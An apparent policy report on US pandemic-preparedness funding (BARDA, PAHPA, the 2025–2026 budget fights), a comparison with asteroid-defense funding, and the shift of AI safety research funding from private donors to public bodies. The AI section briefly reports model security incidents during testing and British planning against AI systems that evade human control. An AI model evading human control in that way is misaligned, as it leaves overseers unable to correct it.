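Many provisions of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the 2006 law that created BARDA, expired in September 2023, although almost nobody in Congress had wanted them to. A Senate committee had approved a renewal bill 17 to 3 that July, according to the AHA's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023). The bill would have encouraged BARDA to develop countermeasures against whole families of viruses, so that it could respond to a disease nobody had yet identified.

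The renewal failed because members tried to attach other measures to it. AAMC's *House Advances PAHPA and CHGME Reauthorization Bills* reports a dispute in the House over whether it was the right bill for addressing drug shortages. Reiling adds that House Republicans and Democrats ended up with separate proposals. A compromise was included in a large health package at the end of 2024, but it failed when the package did. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, blames the size of the act, which covers everything from the national stockpile to the care of children in disasters. Legislators are tempted to add unrelated measures to a popular bill that must pass, and each addition gives someone a reason to object.

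Congress limited the damage from the lapse by continuing to fund BARDA and the stockpile and by extending some of the expired powers for a few months at a time in spending bills. The lapse still created uncertainty for agencies and the companies that supply them. The rules have not been updated since 2019, before COVID-19.

On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another renewal bill. Dunn mentioned new Ebola strains, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill came very late in the current Congress, which ends in early January. Unless both chambers pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

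### How large is the gap?

Federal agencies estimate every year the cost of developing and stockpiling all the medical countermeasures they think the country needs. Their estimate for 2023 to 2027 was $79.5 billion, $46.4 billion more than they would receive if funding stayed flat, according to Center Forward's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2024).

The newest estimate is ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July. It puts the need for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion and the funding gap at $33.5 billion. BARDA, including Project BioShield and pandemic flu, accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap. Its budget would have to rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

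The calculation uses the amounts the administration requested for 2026, and Congress provided more. For BARDA and the stockpile together, the difference was about $675 million:

$33.5 billion − (3 years × $0.675 billion) ≈ $31.5 billion

So the gap remains large on either basis, but it is a weak guide to how much Congress should spend. The agencies that would receive the money estimated their own needs without weighing them against other possible government spending. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the estimate also lacks a coherent plan of action. The figures are more useful when compared with the government's other decisions. For example, three months after the President proposed cutting its budget, ASPR wrote that appropriations "have never been sufficient."

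### The cuts of 2025

In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, canceled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines did not protect people well against infections of the nose and throat such as COVID-19 and flu, and that HHS would move the money to safer and broader technologies. HHS had already canceled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine in May and announced a $500 million program to develop vaccines from whole, killed viruses.

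Kennedy was partly right about infection, since the vaccines' protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But they still prevented a great many deaths, and BARDA had valued mRNA mainly for its speed. A company can redesign an mRNA vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence, while most flu vaccine still comes from viruses grown in chicken eggs, which takes about six months. Critics argued that the government was giving up its fastest tool for a new pandemic because of its shortcomings against a familiar disease. BARDA kept its appropriation, but HHS changed what the money was for without a vote in Congress.

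USAID, the foreign aid agency that had paid for the PREDICT virus search, closed on July 1, 2025. The administration had frozen foreign aid in January and canceled more than 80 percent of the agency's programs by March. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the canceled programs had cost tens of billions of dollars and had not served, or had even harmed, the national interest. The State Department took over the remaining programs. Public health specialists warned that the United States would learn of outbreaks later, because USAID had supported laboratories and disease detection in the countries where new diseases often appear.

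By the middle of 2025, the White House pandemic office had also lost its director and almost all its staff, although the law that created it remained in force. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned that July.

### Congress keeps most of the money

For fiscal 2026 the administration wanted to cut the National Institutes of Health by about 40 percent, to $27.9 billion. Congress gave it $48.7 billion, slightly more than the year before, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026). The CDC's core budget fell by 0.2 percent and ASPR's rose by 1.6 percent, the Congressional Research Service (2026) found. Congress also tried to make its detailed funding amounts binding by directing the administration, in the law's text, to provide the amounts listed in the accompanying tables, according to KFF's *Global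 Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services*.

Programs abroad did worse. Congress approved $9.42 billion for global health, down from $12.4 billion in each of the two previous years but $5.7 billion more than the administration had requested (Health Policy Watch's *$9.42 Billion for Global Health as US Foreign Aid Bill Passes*). Approval did not guarantee spending, and CIDRAP's *Advocates, lawmakers call for release of congressionally approved global health funds* reports on an effort to get the money released.

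The administration proposed new cuts for fiscal 2027. The table combines figures from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* and *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) by NACCHO, which represents local health departments.

| Program ($ millions) | Enacted for 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,050 | 654 | 1,060 |
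| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | 1,060 |
| State and local preparedness | 735 | 350 | 750 |
| Health care preparedness | 307 | 30 | 70 |
| CDC rapid response reserve | 25 | 0 | 35 |

The 38 percent cut to BARDA includes about $105 million for salaries that the administration moved to another line. Without that move, the cut would be 28 percent. A line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow from $10 million to $327 million, apparently mainly to make medicines and their ingredients in the United States. That could help in a pandemic if foreign suppliers stopped shipping antibiotics, but it would not produce a vaccine against a new virus.

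The White House said its health budget would eliminate "bloated, woke, and inefficient programs" and concentrate on nutrition, food and drug safety, and chronic disease. It also wanted to replace the separate foreign aid accounts for HIV, malaria and other diseases with a single flexible fund, which it said would let officials respond to each country's needs (KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State*). The argument has some merit, since BioShield's narrow list of permitted threats once kept it from buying anything for influenza. But a single account makes it harder for outsiders to see which work has shrunk.

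On June 9, the House committee rejected most of the domestic cuts but accepted one of the largest, ending the main hospital preparedness grants and citing a lack of funds. The committee also proposed trimming global health funding to $8.88 billion, according to Fleischer (2026) in *House protects global health and education funding in FY27 bill*. Congress had not agreed on final amounts by early December.

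### Ebola returns in 2026

While Congress worked on these bills, an Ebola outbreak was spreading in Central Africa, and there had also been a hantavirus outbreak. In late June the White House asked for $1.4 billion in emergency Ebola funding. About $800 million was for the immediate response, including treatment, contact tracing and a quarantine center in Kenya for Americans exposed to the virus. Another $500 million was for global health security (Hunnicutt, 2026, *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress*). Critics linked the outbreak to the earlier cuts to disease detection. It is hard to say how much those cuts mattered, because the 2014 Ebola epidemic spread for months while USAID was fully funded.

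The request was part of an $87.6 billion package mainly for a military operation called Epic Fury, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House requests $1.4 billion from Congress to fight Ebola outbreak*. Swine flu money was also included in a war bill in 2009, for Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Ebola request did not bring results as quickly. The temporary spending law that the House took up on September 1 continued 2026 funding levels and had no separate item for Ebola (Congressional Record, 2026).

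In April the administration proposed no 2027 funding for the CDC's rapid response reserve. Two months later it made an emergency request for 56 times the reserve's 2026 appropriation. The House committee proposed small increases for 2027 and approved them before the White House asked for Ebola money, so the outbreak had changed the regular budget very little, if at all.

### Money from other countries

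The World Bank started the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. By the end of 2024, the fund had awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries. Recipients and their partners must add their own money, which may make the improvements more likely to last. But the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year, so two years of grants covered about one month of that need.

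In March 2022, CEPI, the vaccine coalition that donors and governments had set up in 2017, tried to raise $3.5 billion for its next five years. It wanted to cut the development time for a new vaccine to 100 days, which was also the Biden plan's target. Donors pledged a little over $1.5 billion, though this should have been the best time for CEPI to ask, less than two years after its investments had helped produce COVID-19 vaccines. Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks before the fundraising conference, and governments were already turning to other problems.

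WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiation. Drug companies that join its system for sharing virus samples would give WHO access to up to 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of that as a donation. Countries still had to negotiate the details of that system before anyone could sign, and the agreement would take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it. It obliges governments to strengthen their preparedness but does not set an amount each must spend. The United States took no part in the final negotiations. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and Kennedy said the agreement would lock in the failures of the COVID-19 response.

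### The three tests after COVID-19

BARDA, BioShield, the stockpile and the grants to health departments all have their own budget lines, so they pass the first test of sustained funding. Work on new diseases does not pass it, because BARDA's division for influenza and emerging infections still depends mainly on emergency money. Reiling cites an estimate that a proper program for emerging diseases would need $775 million.

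The main domestic programs have also survived two changes of president. The second is stronger evidence that their support is durable, because the new administration tried to cut them and Congress refused. Congress protected their budgets better than their work, as the canceled mRNA projects show. The foreign programs did not survive the second change, when USAID closed.

The third test is whether funding stayed above its old level after the crisis. The results below compare regular appropriations for fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2026, assuming inflation of about 30 percent over the period.

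| Regular program | 2019 ($ millions) | 2026 ($ millions) | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 | 1,050 | +44% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 610 | 1,000 | +26% |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 850 | –11% |
| Health care preparedness | 265 | 307 | –11% |
| State and local preparedness | 675 | 735 | –16% |

BARDA and the stockpile kept a real increase in funding. Together with BioShield, they had about 17 percent more to spend in 2026 than before the pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans. State and local health departments, which had to find cases and vaccinate people, had less than before the pandemic.

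## Why asteroid funding held better than pandemic funding

While health departments were losing money to inflation, NASA was building a $1.6 billion telescope to find asteroids. Six differences between the fields might explain this. Asteroid searchers can count their progress toward a goal. Their work costs less, one agency leads it, and particular contractors and regions gain from it. The two parties seldom fight over it. Much of the money goes to building a spacecraft, whereas a health department needs money every year just to stay ready.

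All six explanations fit the broad contrast between asteroid and pandemic funding, so that contrast is not enough to determine which of them matter. A harder test is to look for cases that contradict an explanation within each field, where some programs did well and others badly.

### What voters reward

Politicians might neglect prevention because it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing federal disaster spending with presidential votes in nearly all US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then tracked each county over time, adjusting for the national result in each election, to see whether the President's party did better where spending had risen.

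For relief, it did. Their model estimates the effect of raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person as follows, with a dollar added to each amount so that counties with no relief could stay in the data:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points for the President's party

At the average level of spending, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain in votes, even when a president started and finished a project within one term. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one from relief.

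Washington spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more of it, or $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent:

0.00105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

Including later years, the total is about $15. The first figure has a wide margin of error in the study, from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the best ones.

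Only relief paid directly to people won votes. Relief spent on shared services, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than spending on preparedness. Voters may therefore have been rewarding money they received, whatever its purpose.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenged the idea that voters do not value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. The survey also described imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on disasters. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

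Gilens and his co-authors also found 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to less than one measure. The result suggests that prevention is not unpopular, but it doesn't suggest that supporting prevention wins votes.

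The two studies can both be right, because survey respondents were told what a governor had done, while real voters seldom hear about a flood wall that worked. Politicians may also misjudge voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Legislators who believe this have little reason to advertise prevention, so voters continue to hear little about it.

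Living through more disasters might not change this. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief understanding public support for natural disaster spending* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who concluded that a lack of disaster experience did not explain people's opposition to preparedness.

This research helps explain why pandemic money arrives after an outbreak, but it predicts equally weak support for asteroid defense, which doesn't pay people directly either. One relevant difference is that Congress can put off preparing for a pandemic and pay for the response later, as it has done several times, but it has not yet had an asteroid disaster to pay for.

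### Sudden disasters and slow ones

In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some disasters change policy and others don't. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or threatens harm, mainly to one area or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

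*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) applied this definition to COVID-19. The pandemic was harmful and rare, but it was not sudden, it struck the whole world, and officials knew of it before the public did. It still took over the political agenda. The paper counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. It reported almost 70 percent more entries for every additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases. That probably understates the effect, because in the usual form of its model a coefficient of 0.706 means that entries roughly doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2.03).

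Attention to COVID-19 led Congress to pass 11 laws on it between March and August 2020, but they addressed the immediate crisis. DeLeo and his colleagues found that none tried to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. They wrote before Congress created the White House pandemic office in 2022.

The 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than COVID-19 does. It was sudden and local, and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time. Yet it had no clear effect on the asteroid budget, while BARDA kept a large increase after COVID-19. How closely an event fits the definition is therefore a poor guide to regular funding. The theory was built to explain attention and policy change, which don't always lead to more money.

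### A target that astronomers can count

An asteroid survey has an unusually clear goal. Anyone can look up what share of the estimated asteroid population astronomers have found, and in principle they will finish. Pandemic preparedness has no comparable measure of progress, because nobody can say what share of future pandemics the country has prevented.

Funding after 2005 does not fit this explanation well. Congress had set a precise goal for the 140-meter survey, but NASA kept spending about $4 million a year. NIAID's biodefense research budget grew to $1.6 billion even though the research had no defined endpoint. The Biden administration's plan to produce a vaccine within 100 days also had an easily measured goal, but Congress did not fund it.

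The target made underfunding visible. In 2010, the National Research Council could tell Congress that $10 million a year would never complete the survey, a more awkward message than a general request for resources. A goal that can be completed also carries a risk, because reaching it gives a government a reason to stop. NASA's search avoided this risk in 2010 only because Congress had already set a harder goal.

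### Cost and the number of agencies

A small program can grow without visible cuts to other programs. This cost explanation works best for the largest pandemic plan. The Biden administration's $65 billion plan, spread over seven to ten years, came to between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year. NASA expected to spend $346 million on planetary defense in fiscal 2027, its peak year, so the pandemic plan was about 19 to 27 times as large.

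Low cost does not explain the difference well for programs of similar size. The federal program that prepares hospitals for emergencies received $307 million in 2026, slightly less than planetary defense was due to get at its peak. The House committee proposed cutting most of it for 2027 while protecting the asteroid telescope. BARDA costs three times as much as either program, yet its budget grew faster than prices. In 2007, NASA declined to request money for the asteroid search even though it would have cost only about $63 million a year.

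Having one lead agency also helps less than it seems to. NASA alone ran the federal asteroid search while its managers were keeping the budget at $4 million, because asteroids competed with their other missions. In pandemic preparedness, BARDA and the hospital program belong to the same office in the health department, yet one fared well and the other badly. Concentrating work in one agency can also be dangerous. When USAID closed in 2025, the country lost much of its overseas disease detection.

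Spending is easier to track when one agency handles it. The government kept no official total of its health security spending, so any decline was hard to see and therefore hard to oppose.

### Contractors and regions

Health departments' funding shrank even though their preparedness grants go to every state. That is hard to explain if local interests decide which programs survive, as Dreier suggested in the case of DART and its Maryland laboratory.

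Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8 percent more relief for each percentage point by which it had favored the President's party in the previous election, but no significant extra preparedness money. Presidents did not seem to think preparedness money was worth using to reward supporters.

The asteroid side also has a counterexample in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a large NASA center that failed for more than a decade to get its asteroid telescope selected.

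Supporters of NASA make a broader regional argument. The AAU's *Community NASA SMD FY27 Letter*, an appeal to Congress from research organizations, points out that NASA's science spending supports economic activity in every state and most congressional districts. This spread of spending may help explain why Congress keeps rejecting deep cuts to NASA science. It can't explain why planetary defense grew faster than the rest of planetary science after 2014, because other planetary science missions also bring jobs.

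Contractors probably matter most when an institution needs a specific project and has an ally on the subcommittee that funds it. DART may be an example, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### Party politics

Planetary defense is not a partisan issue. In 2026, more than 100 House members from both parties signed a letter asking for $1.75 billion more for NASA science, according to The Planetary Society. Pandemic policy became bitterly partisan after 2020, and that conflict influenced the cancellation of mRNA vaccine projects.

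But funding for health departments had been shrinking since 2002, long before the arguments about COVID-19 vaccines. The 2006 preparedness act also lapsed despite broad agreement.

Voters are also less divided than their representatives. Gilens and colleagues found that majorities of Republicans and of Trump voters thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. But the parties differ sharply in whether they trust the government to do the work. In a poll reported in Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats were confident in the federal government's readiness for disasters.

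Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, advises officials that voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is bipartisan, not wasteful, and well explained (Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026)). The $65 billion pandemic plan failed the first condition because Democrats put it in a bill they meant to pass without Republican votes.

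Asteroid funding can run into this kind of trouble too. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* reports that the House committee approved NASA's funding on a party-line vote in May 2026. Democrats objected mainly to the bill's provisions on the Commerce and Justice departments, which were unrelated to space.

### Building a spacecraft and keeping a staff

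A spacecraft has a price, a launch date and a point after which canceling it would waste most of what the government has spent. Because a health department's readiness has none of these, officials can leave a few jobs unfilled each year and nobody will notice until an outbreak.

This explanation also fits funding differences within each field. NASA paid for DART and then for NEO Surveyor, but let maintenance slip at observatories that track asteroids and left its planetary defense office with one full-time civil servant. *FY 2025 NASA Planetary Research And Analysis Funding Cut* (Cowing, 2026) reports a finding by Mark Sykes, of the telescope team, that NASA's funding for planetary research and analysis fell by more than half in fiscal 2025. Those grants cover much more than asteroids, but they pay for the kind of continuing work that should be easy to cut if the explanation is right. After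 COVID-19, the agencies that develop and stockpile vaccines likewise did better in funding than the health departments that have to use them.

There are exceptions in both directions. Infectious disease research is a continuing activity, yet NIAID's biodefense budget was still at its peak five years after the anthrax letters. Research grants may be better protected than health department jobs because they come from the National Institutes of Health, which has many supporters in Congress, and because grant holders notice at once when the money stops. Project BioShield buys finished products, yet Congress took back part of its original fund, and its regular budget has not kept up with inflation since.

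The line between a product and a capacity is also blurred. A vaccine stockpile needs constant replacement, and a telescope is useful only while somebody pays to operate it and follow up its discoveries. Of the six explanations, this one still has the fewest counterexamples. The pattern probably comes from contractors, agency managers and legislators who want something to show for the money. It does not come from voters, since Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward even projects finished within a single term.

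### The three tests side by side

Comparing the two fields gives a different result when each is split in two. The table applies the three tests of sustained funding to asteroid surveys and asteroid missions, and to biodefense research (at NIAID and BARDA) and public health readiness (grants to health departments and hospitals).

| Program | Its own budget line? | Survived a change of president? | Kept its gains? |
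|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys | Yes, as part of planetary defense since fiscal 2019 | Yes, in 2017, 2021 and 2025 | Yes compared with 2009, but little real growth since 2019 |
| Asteroid missions | Yes, in the same line | Mixed: NEO Surveyor did, the Asteroid Redirect Mission did not | No, the money ends with each spacecraft |
| Biodefense research | Yes for BARDA; NIAID's is part of a larger budget | Yes for BARDA, in 2021 and 2025 | Yes, after both anthrax and COVID-19 |
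| Public health readiness | Yes | Yes so far, but hospital grants are at risk for 2027 | No, 11 to 16 percent below 2019 after inflation |

Health departments pass the first two tests but fail the third. Their program survived because it had a budget line and support from both parties, but its value slowly declined.

Biodefense research did at least as well as asteroid surveys. Apart from DART, planetary defense received $59 million in 2019, and NASA projects $81 million for fiscal 2028, after NEO Surveyor's launch. Even allowing only for inflation up to 2026, that is a real increase of about 6 percent:

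$81 million ÷ ($59 million × 1.3) ≈ 1.06

BARDA's funding rose 44 percent over a shorter period. Asteroid funding looks much stronger than pandemic funding mainly because NASA built two spacecraft in a row and people tend to compare asteroid funding with the weakest part of the pandemic budget.

### How little two cases can prove

Planetary defense and pandemic preparedness differ on almost all six explanations at once, so comparing the two fields can't show which of those differences made asteroid funding hold better. Comparing programs within each field helps, but those programs are not independent, because the same Congress funded them under the same budget rules, and asteroid surveys and missions share a budget line.

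Health departments show that a budget line does not always protect a program's value, and NASA's search before 2010 shows that a clear legal goal does not always bring money. But so few cases cannot show how often a budget line or a legal goal helps.

This comparison also covers only fields that eventually won large public sums. Some other neglected danger may have had a measurable goal, a low price and a single lead agency, and still received nothing. A proper study would include such failures, perhaps among efforts to prepare for giant volcanic eruptions or severe solar storms. It would also look at other countries, where legislatures divide up money differently.

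The funding records are also short. Planetary defense has had its own budget line only since fiscal 2019. It has never had to recover from a disaster that its surveys missed, while pandemic preparedness has been through several emergencies, including one that turned many voters against the officials in charge.

The six explanations can also make the history look more orderly than it was, because they leave out the effect of single decisions. None of them would have predicted that pandemic preparedness would lose several billion dollars in 2021 because one senator was worried about inflation and the national debt.

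## 2014 to 2026: AI risk research moves from private donors toward public budgets

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The gift came a few months after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that outperforms people, and just after a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. No accident or new AI model prompted it. Until then, AI risk research had depended on small donations to a few organizations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

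That July the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, which also funded biosecurity work, added $1.2 million because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

### Grants from donors

Open Philanthropy soon became the largest donor in the field. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start a center at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. By mid-2023 its AI safety grants totaled more than $300 million. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, as it tried to attract donors besides its founders.

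The total depends on what counts as AI safety. The OpenAI grant helped build an organization that now sells some of the most powerful models in the world. Another $55 million went to a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI and national security. A total that includes grants like these covers more than research on preventing a catastrophe.

Other donors made their money in technology or cryptocurrency. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, has supported the field for more than a decade. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million. Much of that has gone to advocacy and other work outside research. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund also paid for AI safety projects in 2022, until his exchange collapsed that November. Some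 researchers lost grants they had counted on, and others worried that the bankruptcy court would make them return money they had already spent.

The largest new foundation, the OpenAI Foundation, has hardly begun to show what it will fund. It is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it took its current name when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, with a stake in the company worth about $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience," without dividing the money between them or saying over what period it would spend it. It described resilience as something like cybersecurity for AI, which could include much work that protects society from AI without making the models themselves safer. Even 1 percent of the $25 billion would be $250 million, not far below the total Open Philanthropy had given for AI safety by 2023. But a foundation that owns a large part of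 an AI company is an awkward sponsor for research that might lead governments to restrict that company.

### What the companies spend on their own teams

AI companies also employ safety researchers, and their spending is harder to measure than grants. Outside estimates usually multiply the number of researchers by an assumed cost per person. Suppose that a company has 100 safety researchers who cost $1 million each:

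100 × $1 million = $100 million a year

If the team also uses $50 million worth of computing, the estimate is a third too low. If half of its work is ordinary product development, such as stopping a chatbot from ignoring instructions, the staff figure is twice what it should be. Both errors are likely, because safety research needs a lot of computing and the same training methods can make a model both safer and more useful. Adding company spending to grants therefore gives a falsely precise total.

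A company can also change its plans without outside approval. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

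Companies have also made some grants to outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers in October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety.

### The National Science Foundation's joint program

Open Philanthropy, a private donor, supplied part of the money for the US government's first sizable grant program in this field. In early 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, offered up to $20 million over two years through the program, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Applicants had to show how they would establish that an AI system was safe, including in situations unlike those in its training. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn.

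The arrangement let a donor use NSF's reviewers and its standing with universities, and it let NSF try a new subject for less money. But NSF had set up the program by choice, with no law requiring it and no separate line in the budget, so the agency had no obligation to continue it after the two rounds.

NSF's prospects have since worsened. The President's request for fiscal 2027 would cut the agency's budget by nearly 55 percent. According to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the House bill would provide $7.0 billion, about 20 percent less than in 2026. A cut of that size would make it harder to start any new safety program.

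Congress has shown more interest in giving university researchers computing power. NSF's National AI Research Resource, a pilot that lets academics use computers and data they could not otherwise afford, received $30 million for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to establish the resource in law. Safety researchers can use it, but they share it with everyone else who studies AI.

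### Britain's institute gets a budget line

Britain moved faster. In April 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. That November Sunak held the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, often before their release, and studies how to make them safer. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to emphasize crime and national security.

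The institute has no statute and began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers could reorganize or close it without a vote in Parliament. It does have a budget line, and the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for it, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly figures.

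| Financial year | AISI (£ million) | ARIA (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 184 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 220 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 300 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 300 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 400 |

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, pays for ambitious research in many fields. Its budget was to more than double, while AISI's was to fall by 9 percent and then stay flat, losing value to inflation each year. According to a footnote, AISI's money was meant "to maintain current operations." However, DSIT called the figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programs and years.

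### The money announced in October 2026

The government changed that plan a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the October Budget, promised AISI an additional £120 million. It did not say over how many years. If the institute spent the money evenly from 2027/28 to 2029/30, its budget would rise by two-thirds:

£60 million + (£120 million ÷ 3) = £100 million a year

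Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The government had already responded on October 12 with plans to improve its cyber defenses and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, which act with little human supervision. It was also considering how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised support for AI verification, meaning ways to check developers' claims about their systems, but left the details for later. Given the timing, the incidents are a likely reason for the extra money, though the Treasury's announcement gives a more general one, that the economy will benefit from AI only if the country can withstand the threats AI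 creates.

News reports gave much larger totals. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported a package of about £600 million, mostly for defense against health and security threats from AI. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave a total of more than £700 million, including support for British technology companies. The Treasury listed four items under AI security.

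| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (100); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| Vulnerability center | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and company networks |
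| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |

Of the £415 million, only the £120 million for AISI, less than a third, is for studying AI systems themselves. The other three items are for using AI to defend against attacks or disease. They may reduce the harm from a misused model, but they would not show whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is contributing. Credits let researchers run the companies' models for free. They cannot pay for salaries or laboratory equipment, and they cost the companies less to provide than their listed price, so adding them to the public money would be a mistake.

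Even AISI's regular budget line could change before 2029/30. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the next spending review will take place in 2027.

### British money for outside researchers

AISI spends most of its budget on its own staff and testing, but it has also run several grant programs. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI failures. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

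The Alignment Project, a larger and more unusual fund that AISI started in July 2025, pays researchers in several countries to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. The first £15 million came from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Grants can reach £1 million, and some recipients also get free computing power. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million and AISI announced the first awards, to 60 projects. The fund had grown to £27 million by then.

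Like NSF's program, the Alignment Project uses a public agency to distribute private money, but some of its donors are the companies whose systems the researchers study. A government institute runs the competition, which gives applicants some protection from the donors' preferences. The project has neither a statute nor its own line in DSIT's published plan, so it still depends on new contributions.

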